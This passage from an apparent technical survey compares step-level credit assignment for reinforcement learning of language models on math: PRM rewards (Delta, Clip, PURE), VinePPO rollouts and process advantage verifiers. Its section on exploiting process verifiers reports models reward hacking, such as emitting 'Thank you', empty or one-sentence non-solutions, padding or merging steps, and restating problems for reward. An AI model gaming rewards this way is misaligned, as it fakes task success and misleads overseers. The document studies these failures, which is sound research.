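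As it is, we can subtract the baseline αpₜ₋₁ from the credit R + αpₜ and get

R + α(pₜ − pₜ₋₁).

This is the outcome reward plus own-step credit for progress, a combination that prover-based methods also use. Delta therefore encourages steps that raise the PRM's score, despite its reversed sign. It also has the weakness of own-step credit, because the PRM's scores are not the exact success probabilities of the model being trained. With the weights used, a difference in PRM scores can outweigh a difference of up to 20 percentage points in the chance of success.

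The special treatment of the last step can also give the model an incentive to add an empty step. Suppose the model can either finish its solution or first add an empty step that scores 0.9, with the same chance of success. The empty step gets 0.9 more credit than finishing does, although the total for the solution is the same either way. The synthetic tests compared totals, so they could not reveal this incentive. Applying Clip before Delta removes it, because clipped scores are never positive. Gao and colleagues found that training with Delta alone was stable, so the incentive did not cause a collapse in their run.

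### Measured gains

Gao and colleagues compared the reward designs on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct over five epochs. They measured greedy accuracy, by always choosing the most probable next token, and sampled accuracy, by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward during training | Greedy accuracy on MATH (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
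| Outcome reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| + outcome reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| + summed PRM scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| + normalised PRM scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| + normalised PRM scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Delta clearly prevents the collapse, but its advantage over the outcome reward alone is much less certain. It raises greedy accuracy by 0.10 points, or five of the 5,000 test problems. The combination raises it by 0.86 points, not much more than the standard error of about 0.65 for a single accuracy at this level, and Gao and colleagues report no repeat runs. The gains in sampled accuracy are somewhat larger. The outcome reward model added nothing, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the trainer already having the true outcome.

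They then used Clip and Delta together on six models. The table gives accuracy on MATH with the outcome reward alone, then with the PRM rewards added. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| Model (all "Instruct" versions) | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 30.58 → 31.44 | 27.05 → 28.20 | 61.70 → 61.70 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 70.26 → 70.94 | 66.29 → 68.13 | 88.46 → 88.58 |
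| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.34 → 76.78 | 74.22 → 74.63 | 90.54 → 90.76 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.14 → 60.54 | 56.39 → 58.17 | 83.40 → 83.22 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 76.42 → 76.00 | 73.12 → 74.09 | 91.08 → 91.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.16 → 83.38 | 79.95 → 81.22 | 92.46 → 92.60 |

Gao and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent except for the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B. Their detailed results also include a tie and a small fall in Pass@16. On GSM8K, the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-7B fell by 0.08 points, and the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed at 95.07%.

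Averaged over the six models, the gains on MATH are about 0.4 points in greedy accuracy, 1.2 in sampled accuracy and 0.1 in Pass@16. This suggests that the PRM rewards mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. The PRM contributed little to the largest improvement over an untrained model, which was 28.46 points in sampled accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The untrained model often produced strange characters when sampled, and training on the outcome reward alone recovered 27.19 of those points.

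### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, propose a different remedy, called PURE. When researchers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. PURE uses the lowest score in training too. If step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

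- min(rₜ, …, r_T) if t ≤ w,
- 0 if t > w.

For scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, summing gives the steps credits of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8, while PURE gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Another step with a score of 0.9 would raise the sum but not change the minimum. In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by the weight exp(−rₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ), with the temperature τ set to 0.1, and then sum the results. As τ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score.

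They trained their PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. With summed scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, even when they added outcome rewards. In one sample, the PRM gave high scores to the opening steps, which discussed how to approach the problem, and low scores to the faulty calculations that followed. Summing made the discussion more likely and the calculations less likely, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them.

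Training with the minimum lasted much longer. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of competition-level problems. In the last column, the trainer also checked final answers on a tenth of the training problems.

| Model | Outcome reward only (%) | PRM with minimum (%) | PRM with minimum + 10% outcome checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
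| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Cheng and colleagues also found that the PRM-based runs needed about 30% as many training steps to match the outcome-only run on a subset of MATH. The five-point lead of the mixed method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less solid than it looks because it comes mostly from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% against 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. The scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which tends to inflate all of them.

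The minimum does not satisfy the shaping condition, because it differs between solutions and depends on a learned model. It removes the reward for adding good-looking steps but rewards leaving out risky ones. With the PRM as the only reward, the model began exploiting it at about training step 270. The model learned to write "Thank you" or nothing, and the PRM gave these replies high scores because it scored each step without information about whether more would follow. Outcome checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main runs.

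Two other failures had different causes. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of other solutions from every step, the model wrote its whole solution as one very long step. Normalising step rewards before adding them up creates this bias against extra steps. When they doubled the weight of the process rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365, just after long, repetitive solutions with correct answers began to appear. The answer check rewarded these solutions, and the PRM did not mark the repetition as a fault.

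Cheng and colleagues blame summation for this kind of exploitation, and the survey by Yang and colleagues repeats that diagnosis. But the experiment by Cheng and colleagues summed the scores themselves, not the changes between them. A sum of changes cannot exceed the difference between two potentials, however many steps the model writes, and Gao and colleagues summed Delta's rewards without a collapse. The evidence against summing scores is therefore stronger than the evidence against summing rewards in general.

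### Other ways to exploit a process verifier

Reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task, also occurs when step rewards are not summed. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using only PRM scores as the reward. One PRM estimated the probability of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. Progress rewards that end in a learned score also add up to the last step's score, apart from a constant for each problem.

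To find out what the model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to problems from the following year without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model's solutions. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. The rest remained after rephrasing, but it does not necessarily reflect sound reasoning. The rise in scores without a matching rise in accuracy is stronger evidence against the PRM than the low accuracy alone, since the problems were probably too hard for such a small model to improve much under any reward.

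A second PRM looked for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score, much as in PURE. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which the PRM did not penalise because it contained no error.

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports opposite failures depending on how the trainer counts steps. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, models split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the share of correct ones. When the trainer divided rewards by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step.

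A model can also pad its text without adding steps. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and earned a process reward when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, so its responses became very long and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. In response, the researchers told the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

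It is hard to measure how far a process reward departs from the quality of mathematical reasoning, because no program can compute that quality exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it. Models explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing some of the request's ten features. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features determined each decision.

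A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on a flawed reward that checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalise unnecessary ones. The flawed reward reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features where three were enough. Explanations became shorter on average during these runs, so a length penalty would not have caught the unnecessary features. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

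The flawed reward lowered the true score by about 0.22 in the original runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models. Flaws did little harm when the reward still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. Models trained with one access rule missing from the verifier, or with similar features lumped together, ended with true scores between 0.806 and 0.875.

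With Delta, if the PRM overrates every possible next step by the same amount, the error does not affect the choice among steps that continue the solution. But if it overrates only the empty steps, training makes them more likely.

A PRM's training also affects how easily a model can exploit it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares a PRM trained on step labels with one trained without them. The researchers built the second PRM from a language model and trained it on the model's own estimates of where errors were likely. Models quickly exploited the PRM trained on labels. They still exploited the second PRM, but less often and less severely. When the second PRM supplied the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 4% more accurate after training than with an outcome reward.

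## Rollouts from the policy being trained: VinePPO

A model can exploit a learned reward model, raising its scores without improving its solutions. VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) estimates the value of a solution prefix by having the model complete it several times and checking the answers, so it uses no learned scores.

VinePPO modifies PPO, which normally trains a second neural network alongside the policy. This value network, or critic, predicts the return from each prefix, and PPO uses these predictions to compute advantages. VinePPO removes the critic and keeps the rest of PPO.

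### From rollouts to credit

One round of training goes as follows.

1. The current policy writes eight solutions to each problem. A program cuts every solution into steps. For MATH it cuts at line breaks and punctuation, and tries to split steps of more than 100 characters again, for instance at an equals sign.
2. The trainer feeds each prefix sₜ back to the same policy and samples K completions. The default is K = 9.
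3. The fraction of these completions that end correctly is the estimated value V̂(sₜ).
4. The estimated advantage of step t is V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ). For the last step it is R − V̂(s_T), since a finished solution needs no estimate.
5. PPO uses this number as the credit for every token in the step. It does not train on the extra completions, which serve only to estimate values.

In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the problem asks for g(4). In its second step, the model proposes to find f(x) when x = 4, when it should look for the x that makes f(x) equal to 4. That step has an estimated advantage of −0.6, and the model cannot solve the problem afterwards. The other four steps have an advantage of 0. GRPO would give all five steps the same negative credit.

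VinePPO adds no reward to the task, so the shaping condition does not apply. The model still maximises the outcome reward minus a KL penalty, and the value differences only replace the advantages that PPO would otherwise compute from its critic.

VinePPO uses own-step credit, which can push training in the wrong direction if the values are wrong. But its rollouts come from the policy being trained, so V̂ equals V^π on average, and the expected credit for a step is its true advantage. Using fewer rollouts, even K = 1, makes the credit noisier but doesn't bias it.

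VinePPO is named after the "vine" variant of an older algorithm, trust region policy optimisation. That variant also sampled several continuations from intermediate states. This requires returning to an intermediate state, which few environments allow, but a language model can continue from any text.

### Accuracy and training time

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two open models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on MATH and GSM8K. They first fine-tuned each model on the worked solutions in the training set. They then compared VinePPO with five other methods:

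- PPO with a critic, after an extensive search for good settings.
- GRPO.
- RLOO, which resembles GRPO but leaves a solution's own reward out of the average that serves as its baseline.
- RestEM, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own correct solutions.
- DPO-Positive, which trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution.

Every method trained on 64 solutions per problem. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. On MATH, PPO reached 42.8% with the 7B model. Each accuracy is an average over 16 rounds of sampled answers, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the variation between training runs.

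PPO is the most informative comparison because VinePPO uses the same settings and changes only the advantage estimates. GRPO and RLOO were tuned separately for stable training and ran with a KL coefficient of 0.003, thirty times the 0.0001 used for PPO and VinePPO. That difference could explain part of VinePPO's lead over GRPO and RLOO.

VinePPO uses more computation than PPO for the same number of solutions. At K = 9, a solution of ten equally long steps needs 90 rollouts, which contain about as much text as 50 full solutions. Training time is therefore a fairer measure than the number of solutions. The last two columns of the table compare how much training the methods needed to reach PPO's best accuracy.

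| Model | PPO, seconds per iteration | VinePPO, seconds per iteration | Reduction in iterations | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9× | 3.0× |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8× | 1.51× |

For the larger model, VinePPO needs 2.8 times fewer iterations and each takes 1.87 times as long, which is consistent with the reported 1.5-fold saving in time. For the smaller model, 9 times fewer iterations at 4.75 times the length would save a factor of only 1.9. The reported factor of 3.0 would require VinePPO's early iterations to be much faster than its average iteration. VinePPO also saves memory because it has no critic, which for a 7B model takes 112 GB with its optimiser.

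Kazemnejad and colleagues tested K = 1, 3 and 9 with RhoMath 1.1B. Accuracy rose with K, and training converged sooner overall even though more rollouts slowed each iteration. VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than PPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Higher sampling temperatures produce more varied solutions. In a shorter test with the 7B model, VinePPO learned faster at higher temperatures, while PPO diverged at a temperature of 1.0.

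### What the critic gets wrong

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of many prefixes with 256 rollouts each and compared the critic's predictions with these estimates. In one test, they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked how often the critic gave the best step the highest value. For most of the training run, the 7B model's critic did so about one time in five, the rate expected by chance. Rollout estimates identified the best step much more often.

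This critic was well trained by the usual measure, with predictions that explained 70 to 90% of the variance in true values. But a critic can explain most of the variance by recognising which problems are easy and which solutions have already failed. To compare alternative next steps, it must detect much smaller differences within one solution.

The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the errors of the rollout estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorization early on because the openings of solutions resemble the training data, whereas later steps vary more. The rollout estimates become more accurate because the model's continuations become more predictable as the solution gets longer.

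The critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for VinePPO's. With nine rollouts, VinePPO can be this accurate only if most prefixes have values near 0 or 1. If the true value is 0.5, for example, the closest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both more than 0.05 away. This fits the earlier finding that most steps have an advantage near zero, because once a solution is almost certain to succeed or fail, later steps cannot change its chances much.

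The PPO run used generalised advantage estimation with λ = 1, the best setting in a search over values from 0.95 to 1. The critic's prediction therefore served only as a baseline, and errors in it did not bias the expected gradient, so VinePPO's lead over this PPO run cannot come from removing such a bias.

### The objection that own-policy progress adds nothing

Adding progress to the outcome reward changes only the size of the expected update if progress is computed from exact values under the policy being trained. Setlur and colleagues therefore conclude that a trainer should measure progress under a separate prover policy.

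VinePPO's results are consistent with this argument, which is about the expected gradient. VinePPO and outcome-only training have the same expected gradient, but each estimates it from a limited number of solutions, and one estimate can be much noisier than the other.

Let p be the true chance of success before a step and q the chance after it. One rollout succeeds or fails, so its outcome has variance p(1 − p) before the step and q(1 − q) after it. Averaging K independent rollouts divides the variance by K. The variances of two independent averages add when we subtract one from the other, so

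Var[V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)] = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / K.

Outcome credit with a perfect critic, R − p, has variance q(1 − q) once the step is known, because the rest of the solution may still succeed or fail. The following table gives the standard deviations for a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged.

| Credit | Chance of success 0.5 | Chance of success 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| R minus the exact value | 0.50 | 0.22 |
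| Rollout difference, K = 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Rollout difference, K = 3 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Rollout difference, K = 9 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Rollout difference, K = 256 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With nine rollouts (K = 9), the variance is 4.5 times lower than with a perfect critic. The variances are equal at K = 2. At K = 1, VinePPO is noisier than PPO would be with a perfect critic, but real critics make errors that also add noise.

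Near a 50% chance of success, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.24, which is larger than most true differences between steps. If a step raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.6, the estimated difference is negative about 25% of the time and zero about 17% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take 200 rollouts per prefix. Training can work despite these errors because they average to zero over the 512 solutions in each iteration, but the credit given to a single step is weak evidence about that step.

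An error in one value estimate also affects the steps on both sides of it. If V̂(sₜ₊₁) is too low by chance, step t gets too little credit and step t + 1 gets too much by the same amount. In another example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, where the model adds 2 to a fraction, two consecutive steps have advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contains a mistake or an insight. An unlucky batch of rollouts from the state between them would produce this pattern, and so would a real but brief risk of error.

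Setlur and colleagues' second objection is that if a policy almost never succeeds, its values are near zero everywhere and so are its advantages. More rollouts only partly solve this problem. If the chance of success is 2% from each of two successive prefixes, all 18 rollouts fail 70% of the time, and the estimated difference is then zero. VinePPO would still get some signal, because it samples from many prefixes and a few rollouts would succeed. But it does not train on the successful rollouts, so it cannot learn directly from these rare correct solutions.

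### How reliable rollout estimates are

The variance formula assumes that a model continuing from a re-fed prefix behaves as it did when it first wrote that prefix. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this assumption for credit assigned to single tokens by replacing a token with an alternative and comparing the outcomes of the continuations. One pass resumed from the model's exact internal state, a second repeated the first, and a third re-fed the text.

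Matteson looked at tokens where the model was nearly undecided. The two identical passes disagreed on 9 to 23% of the credit estimates, and re-feeding changed estimates 14 to 28 percentage points more often than that. These figures are for single continuations at the most sensitive tokens, so they probably overstate the problem for averages of nine rollouts between whole steps, but they suggest that the formula gives a lower limit on the noise. Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical continuations to measure this noise.

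Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested value differences directly in *FORKGRPO*. They used a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and can in principle fill in the tokens in any order. They made it write from left to right, so its prefixes work as they do in other language models. On GSM8K, they drew 32 continuations from each of a set of prefixes and compared the resulting values with estimates from fewer continuations.

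| Rollouts per prefix | Same sign of the value difference | Average error in value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.4% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 0.22 |
| 8 | 92.3% | 0.07 |
| 16 | 94.8% | 0.06 |

Rewards were +1 and −1, so the errors are half as large when expressed as probabilities. Eight rollouts gave the same sign as 32 in 92.3% of cases, much more often than expected from the calculation for a small change near 50%. This may be partly because many values on GSM8K are close to certain success or failure, where rollouts vary little. The measure also counts two differences of exactly zero as agreement.

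The test probably also overstates reliability. Jia and colleagues describe the smaller samples as subsamples, so they may be drawn from the 32 continuations that serve as the reference. A sample of 16 would then make up half of the reference. In addition, sampling theory predicts that doubling the rollouts from four to eight should cut the error by about a third, but the reported error falls by two thirds.

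### Cheaper and less noisy estimates

One way to reduce the computation is to estimate values at fewer places. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) divides a solution into segments, samples rollouts only at the boundaries, and uses the difference between successive boundary values as the segment's credit. If every token in a segment gets this credit, the expected gradient stays correct, because the value at the end of the segment is an unbiased estimate of how the solution will turn out. But good and bad steps within a segment then get the same credit.

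The researchers also give credit only to a few critical tokens, arguing that these cause most of the change in value. They report that this improved accuracy. It also leaves the other tokens out of the update, so the expected gradient no longer exactly matches that of the outcome reward.

Jia and colleagues' ForkGRPO takes rollouts from only three prefixes of one solution. The prefixes end in the first half of the solution, where rewards vary more, preferably at a break between sentences or lines where the model is uncertain about the next token. ForkGRPO samples eight continuations from each prefix and eight from the problem. Unlike VinePPO, it also trains on the continuations, comparing those that share a prefix as GRPO would.

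To limit noise, it shrinks small differences. A value difference ΔV becomes

ΔV × ΔV² / (ΔV² + u),

where u is an upper limit on the variance of the estimate. With eight rollouts and rewards of ±1, u is 0.25 between two estimated values. A difference of 1 then becomes 0.8, while a difference of 0.25, which a single continuation can cause, becomes 0.05. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the shrinkage can introduce bias. Steps that make small but real progress lose most of their credit, and more solutions will not restore it.

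Jia and colleagues separated the effects of the method's parts in short training runs with five random seeds each. All runs in the table started from the same trained model and continued for ten updates with 32 scored completions per problem.

| Training signal | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO on 32 full solutions | 89.14 ± 0.38 |
| Comparisons between continuations only | 89.69 ± 0.21 |
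| Value differences only | 89.45 ± 0.29 |
| Both | 90.31 ± 0.06 |

Adding value differences to the comparisons raised accuracy by 0.62 points with the same sampled text. This is good evidence that the differences help, but ten updates are too few to tell whether they raise final accuracy or only speed up learning. In full training runs, ForkGRPO beat an earlier GRPO method for the same model by 0.4 to 1.2 points on four benchmarks, with one run per method and task.

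Jia and colleagues also reduced the number of rollouts by starting with four per prefix and drawing four more only if the first four had different outcomes. This made sampling 1.76 times faster and lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 90.4% to 90.3%.

A trained PRM can replace rollouts during reinforcement learning, but its scores may jump between steps for no good reason. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce these jumps in *TDRM* with temporal-difference learning, which trains the score of a prefix towards the rewards of the next few steps plus the model's own score for the prefix that ends after those steps. The average mismatch between successive scores fell from 0.281 with an ordinary PRM to 0.174. But smoother scores are not necessarily more accurate. In the opening example, the decisive expansion should raise the score by 0.6, and a PRM that spread this rise over several steps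 would give credit to the wrong steps.

The smoother PRM was usually better at choosing among finished solutions. With 1,024 candidates per problem from a 7B model, it chose a correct solution for 58.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary PRM. With 128 candidates from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it did worse than the ordinary PRM, at 43.2% against 44.4%.

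For reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues added the PRM's score for a late prefix to the outcome reward and used the total as the reward for the whole solution. This rewards the estimated value rather than its change, so the experiment does not test progress rewards. The best weights were 0.2 for the PRM and 0.8 for the outcome. The table shows accuracy after training on 2,500 problems with the outcome reward alone and then with the PRM added.

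| Model | Average over five test sets (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 10.7 → 10.8 | 29.8 → 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.3 → 23.8 | 58.0 → 52.8 |
| GLM4-9B | 40.8 → 41.8 | 72.8 → 72.2 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 75.0 → 76.7 | 95.6 → 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.8 → 36.6 | 67.6 → 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.9 → 47.6 | 73.2 → 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.2 → 49.7 | 75.4 → 79.8 |

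The average rose for all seven models, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell for five of them. The average weights small and large test sets equally. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 11 of 30 problems on AIME 2024 instead of 7, which alone was enough to produce its 2.7-point gain in the average.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their method needs only 2,500 problems to match earlier training on 50,100. Most of that reduction does not come from the PRM, because with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the outcome reward alone reached an average of 35.8% on the 2,500 problems, compared with 30.2% for the earlier training.

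## Progress measured under a different policy: process advantage verifiers

Measuring progress under the model's own policy leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure it under a second policy, the prover μ. The base policy π still generates the solutions, and they train a process advantage verifier (PAV) to estimate how much each step changes the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer.

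### Why the change and not the level

Setlur and colleagues begin with beam search, which extends several unfinished solutions in parallel, scores every extension and keeps the best few. In their example, the beam holds two prefixes, A and B, from which the base policy succeeds 60% and 30% of the time. The policy proposes three next steps from each, and the search keeps only two of the six extensions.

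| Step | Value before | Value after | Progress | Value + 0.5 × progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.450 |
| A3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.750 |
| B1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.600 |
| B2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.375 |
| B3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.225 |

A search that ranks extensions by value keeps A3 and A1, although A1 lowered the chance of success. If the search adds progress to the value with any weight above 0.2, it keeps A3 and B1 instead. Setlur and colleagues describe this as a better balance between exploiting prefixes that already look good and exploring others.

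If the base policy finishes both prefixes, at least one solution is correct 86.5% of the time with A3 and A1 and 85% of the time with A3 and B1, so the example does not show that the second pair is better. An exact value already includes everything a step has contributed, so past progress adds no information about the chance of success. The case for using progress in search therefore has to rest on diversity. Diversity may help because two extensions of the same prefix may share a flaw and estimated values may be wrong.

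In reinforcement learning, rewarding the level, Q^μ(s,a), gives the same expected gradient as rewarding the change, A^μ(s,a), if each reward is credited only to its own step, because the two differ by V^μ(s), which does not depend on the step. In practice, training with Q^μ failed. The model learned to open every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover nearly always succeeds from a restated problem, so the restatement earned almost full reward, although its A^μ would have been about zero. Three of the four sample solutions that Setlur and colleagues print end in a wrong answer. One gives the number of ways to choose 4 people from 25 as 104,005, but the correct number is 12,650.

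Setlur and colleagues attribute the benefit of A^μ to lower variance. When a step has a credit near 1, training makes it more likely each time the model generates it, even if the alternatives are just as good. Correcting this would require many samples of those alternatives.

### Why a separate prover, and which one

A separate prover helps only if its progress differs between steps. For a very weak prover, as for a base policy that rarely succeeds, progress is close to zero on almost every step.

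A very strong prover fails for the opposite reason, as Setlur and colleagues illustrate with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One step subtracts the second equation from twice the first, which gives x = 1. Another step gives the incorrect equation 10x + 9y = 25. A strong prover solves the problem from either prefix, because it recovers from the error by starting again, so both steps make zero progress. A less capable prover that succeeds only after the correct step gives the correct prefix a value of 1 and the incorrect prefix a value of 0.

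Neither extreme would mislead training if the values were exact. When A^μ is near zero, only the outcome term remains, so the trainer runs a prover but still gets the outcome-only update. Setlur and colleagues look for provers between these extremes. They call a prover complementary if it distinguishes between the steps that the base policy writes without ranking them very differently from the base policy.

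### The objective and the effective credit

Let π′ be the policy from the previous training iteration, and let dₜ^π′ be the distribution of prefixes that it reaches at step t. The objective of Setlur and colleagues is

J(π) = E_π[R] + α Σₜ E_{s∼dₜ^π′} E_{a∼π(·|s)} [A^μ(s,a)].

Taking the gradient and then setting π′ = π gives

∇J = E[ Σₜ (Q^π(sₜ,aₜ) + αA^μ(sₜ,aₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Setlur and colleagues call the sum in brackets the effective reward. It is a credit, because Q^π already covers everything that happens after the step.

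The prefixes in the second term come from the old policy, so the gradient treats them as fixed. It registers that a more probable step brings more or less progress at that prefix, but not that the step leads to different prefixes later. Each step is thus credited with its own progress only. If the prefixes came from π itself, the progress terms would cancel along each solution to R − V^μ(s₁), and each step would get return-to-go credit. The two credits are:

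- own-step: Q^π + αQ^μ − αV^μ(sₜ)
- return-to-go: Q^π + αQ^π − αV^μ(sₜ)

In both, V^μ(sₜ) is only a baseline. The method therefore differs from outcome-only training only in that it replaces Q^π with Q^μ in the part weighted by α, so it judges a step partly by how likely the prover would be to succeed from there. Up to scale, a step's credit is the chance of success if the prover wrote the rest of the solution with probability α/(1 + α) and the model wrote it otherwise. For reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues chose α = 5 for Gemma 2B and α = 3 for Gemma 9B, two of Google's open models, which correspond to the prover finishing 83% and 75% of the time. In beam search they used smaller weights, between 0.2 and 0.5.

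The choice between these two credits predates language-model training. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) considers a learner with estimates of an expert's future costs. If the learner optimises the sum of the expert's advantages over a whole episode, the terms cancel, leaving a problem as hard as the original. Earlier imitation methods avoided this by choosing the action with the best expert advantage in each state and ignoring its effect on later states. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, but keep Q^π in the credit because a policy that follows the prover's advantages alone may improve on the prover only slightly.

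*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) later implements the same credit. Every token in a step gets the outcome of the solution minus the average outcome of a group, plus α times the progress of that step alone. This implementation estimates the values from rollouts instead of training a PAV.

Own-step credit can reinforce part of a failed solution, because a step that raised the prover's chances can become more likely even if the final answer is wrong. Setlur and colleagues see this as the main benefit for exploration. It does not require a separate prover, since VinePPO also gives positive credit to good steps in failed solutions. A separate prover provides a different measure of which steps are good.

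### Best-of-K provers

One way to get a stronger prover without a second model is to give the base policy several attempts. A best-of-K policy samples K solutions and returns the one that an outcome verifier scores highest. If the verifier is perfect, the policy fails only when all K attempts fail, so

Q^μ(s,a) = 1 − (1 − Q^π(s,a))^K.

With K = 4, values of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.34 and 0.59, so a difference of 0.10 grows to 0.25. Values of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.998 and 0.9999, so the same difference almost disappears. The table shows the prover's progress for three steps and several values of K.

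| Base policy's value before and after | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.201 |
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.246 | 0.263 | 0.034 |
| 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No single K suits every prefix. A prover with K = 32 attempts distinguishes well between steps on a problem that the base policy almost never solves, but it hardly distinguishes a step from which the base policy succeeds 10% of the time from one where it succeeds 20% of the time.

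The formula also limits what such a prover can contribute. Q^μ rises whenever Q^π rises, so a best-of-K prover with exact values always ranks two steps from the same prefix as the base policy does. For small changes in value,

A^μ ≈ K(1 − V^π)^(K−1) × A^π.

With K = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 at a value of 0.1 and 0.03 at a value of 0.8. The prover therefore keeps each step's direction the same but gives more weight to steps at difficult prefixes. A higher learning rate would instead enlarge all updates equally.

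This agreement holds only while the prover's values come from the current policy. Setlur and colleagues used best-of-4 provers in search. For reinforcement learning, they used the fine-tuned 2B and 9B models from before that training as provers, and kept the PAVs fixed as the policy changed. The values from a fixed prover can come to rank steps differently from the current policy's own values.

### The policy-improvement theorem

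Setlur and colleagues support the idea of complementary provers with a theorem about one training update. The update multiplies the probability of each step by exp(η(A^π + αA^μ)), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For α = 1, the theorem states that for some positive constant C the average value over prefixes rises by at least

Cη · E_s[ Var_{a∼π} A^μ(s,a) ] + Cη · E_s E_{a∼π}[ A^μ(s,a) A^π(s,a) ].

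The variance measures how strongly the prover distinguishes between the base policy's steps. The second term, alignment, is positive if the prover and the base policy tend to favour the same steps.

The theorem assumes exact values, a small η and a tabular policy, in which training can adjust the probability of each step at each prefix separately. A language model has too few parameters for that, and an update at one prefix also changes its behaviour at others.

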